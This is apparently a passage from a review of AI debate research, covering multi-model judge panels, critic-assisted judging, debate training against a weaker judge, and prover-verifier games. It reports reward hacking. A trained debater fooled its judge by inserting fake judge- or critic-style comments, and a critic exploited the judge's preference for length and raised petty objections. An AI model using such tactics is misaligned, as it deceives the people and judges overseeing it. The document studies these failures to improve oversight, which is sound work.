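In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. With different models on the panel, this pattern reversed, and discussion made panels of seven more accurate. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they are a poor substitute for independent judges.

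Elasky and colleagues suggest why debate helps some model judges and not others. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The setup did not require any model to defend an answer it assessed as wrong.

In three of the five pairings of models, the judge did significantly better after hearing both the proposer and a critic than after hearing the proposer alone. The gains were 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong solutions. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

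The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, neither condition held. Those judges checked less once a critic had spoken and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise, so they were not using the same rule in every case. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general law. The first condition does fit Carro's results, though, since a judge who already gets nine questions in ten right may have little to learn from a debate.

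### Training debaters against a judge

In all of these studies of language-model debates, the debaters had no training against the judge. Such training can reward them for exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and until 2026 there was little evidence about its effects. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems while a weaker model judged its answers. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.) The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

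In the setup with one advocate, Alice wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the setup with two opponents, Bob then criticised Alice's solution and earned whatever share of the reward she lost. The same model played both Alice and Bob. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and Alice's reward was their average.

When Alice worked alone, she learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to insert comments made to look like the judge's or Bob's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the researchers never changed the judge. Keeping the same model as judge therefore does not guarantee the same judging rule, because a debater can learn to write text that the judge handles differently.

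When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone and 77.3% when she was rewarded directly for right answers. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because, on a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

But Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs he won almost every time by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favoured length. Limiting him to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Bob also learned to raise petty objections, which the zero-sum rule rewards, even when a prompt told him to confirm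 correct solutions.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also made solutions more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge more. The problems in that study were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting how long it could reason.

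The judge also has a harder task in these experiments than in the theorems. In the formal games, one wrong step decides the debate, but in Kenton's version the judge had to say whether the final answer was right. Even if Bob exposed a mistake in Alice's reasoning, her answer could still be right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out.

The researchers also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers, to persuade the judge of the truth. Progress was slow, although Bob could learn to recognise correct solutions. So a debater that can recognise the correct answer can still struggle to convince a fallible judge of it.

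### Training the judge as well

In a prover-verifier game, the judge learns along with the prover. Anil and colleagues introduced these games for neural networks in 2021, using a prover that sends one message and a judge that then decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, report that when Kirchner and colleagues trained language models this way in 2024, helpful provers became more accurate and judges became harder to fool. They also describe a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues in which training the advocates made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy.

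Hammond and Adam-Day give a problem that has a valid proof system and prove that the best outcome of Anil's game on that problem need not be valid. They also prove that a valid system need not be the best outcome. Training may also fail to produce soundness because it usually reduces the average error on the examples the judge sees, whereas soundness has to hold for every false claim and every dishonest prover.

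"Neural Interactive Proofs" proposes games in which a judge questions one or more provers. With ideal players, a judge who can ask one prover several questions can check claims in PSPACE, and a judge who can question two separate provers can check claims in NEXP. The paper tests its protocols on a toy problem, deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels, and on using language models to check computer code.

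### Reading less and debating longer

None of these experiments tests whether a judge can rule correctly after reading only about log n bits. The people in Carro's and Liu's studies read whole debates, and the language models in Elasky's and Kenton's studies received the full exchange. Barnes's physics debates came closer, because the judges were supposed to focus on the last round, but they could read the earlier rounds for context. Guan and colleagues counted the judge's questions in their rewinding experiment, but a small image classifier answered them. To test this, researchers would need to give people records of very different lengths, let a debater point to one place in each, and measure how much the people had to read to rule correctly.

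The theorems also predict that longer debates can settle harder questions. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice reply to Bob helped only when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. With this extra turn, the weakened judge did almost as well as the normal judge did without it, although both debaters used bold type and capital letters. Neither team chose problems known to need many turns, so the results don't contradict the theorems.
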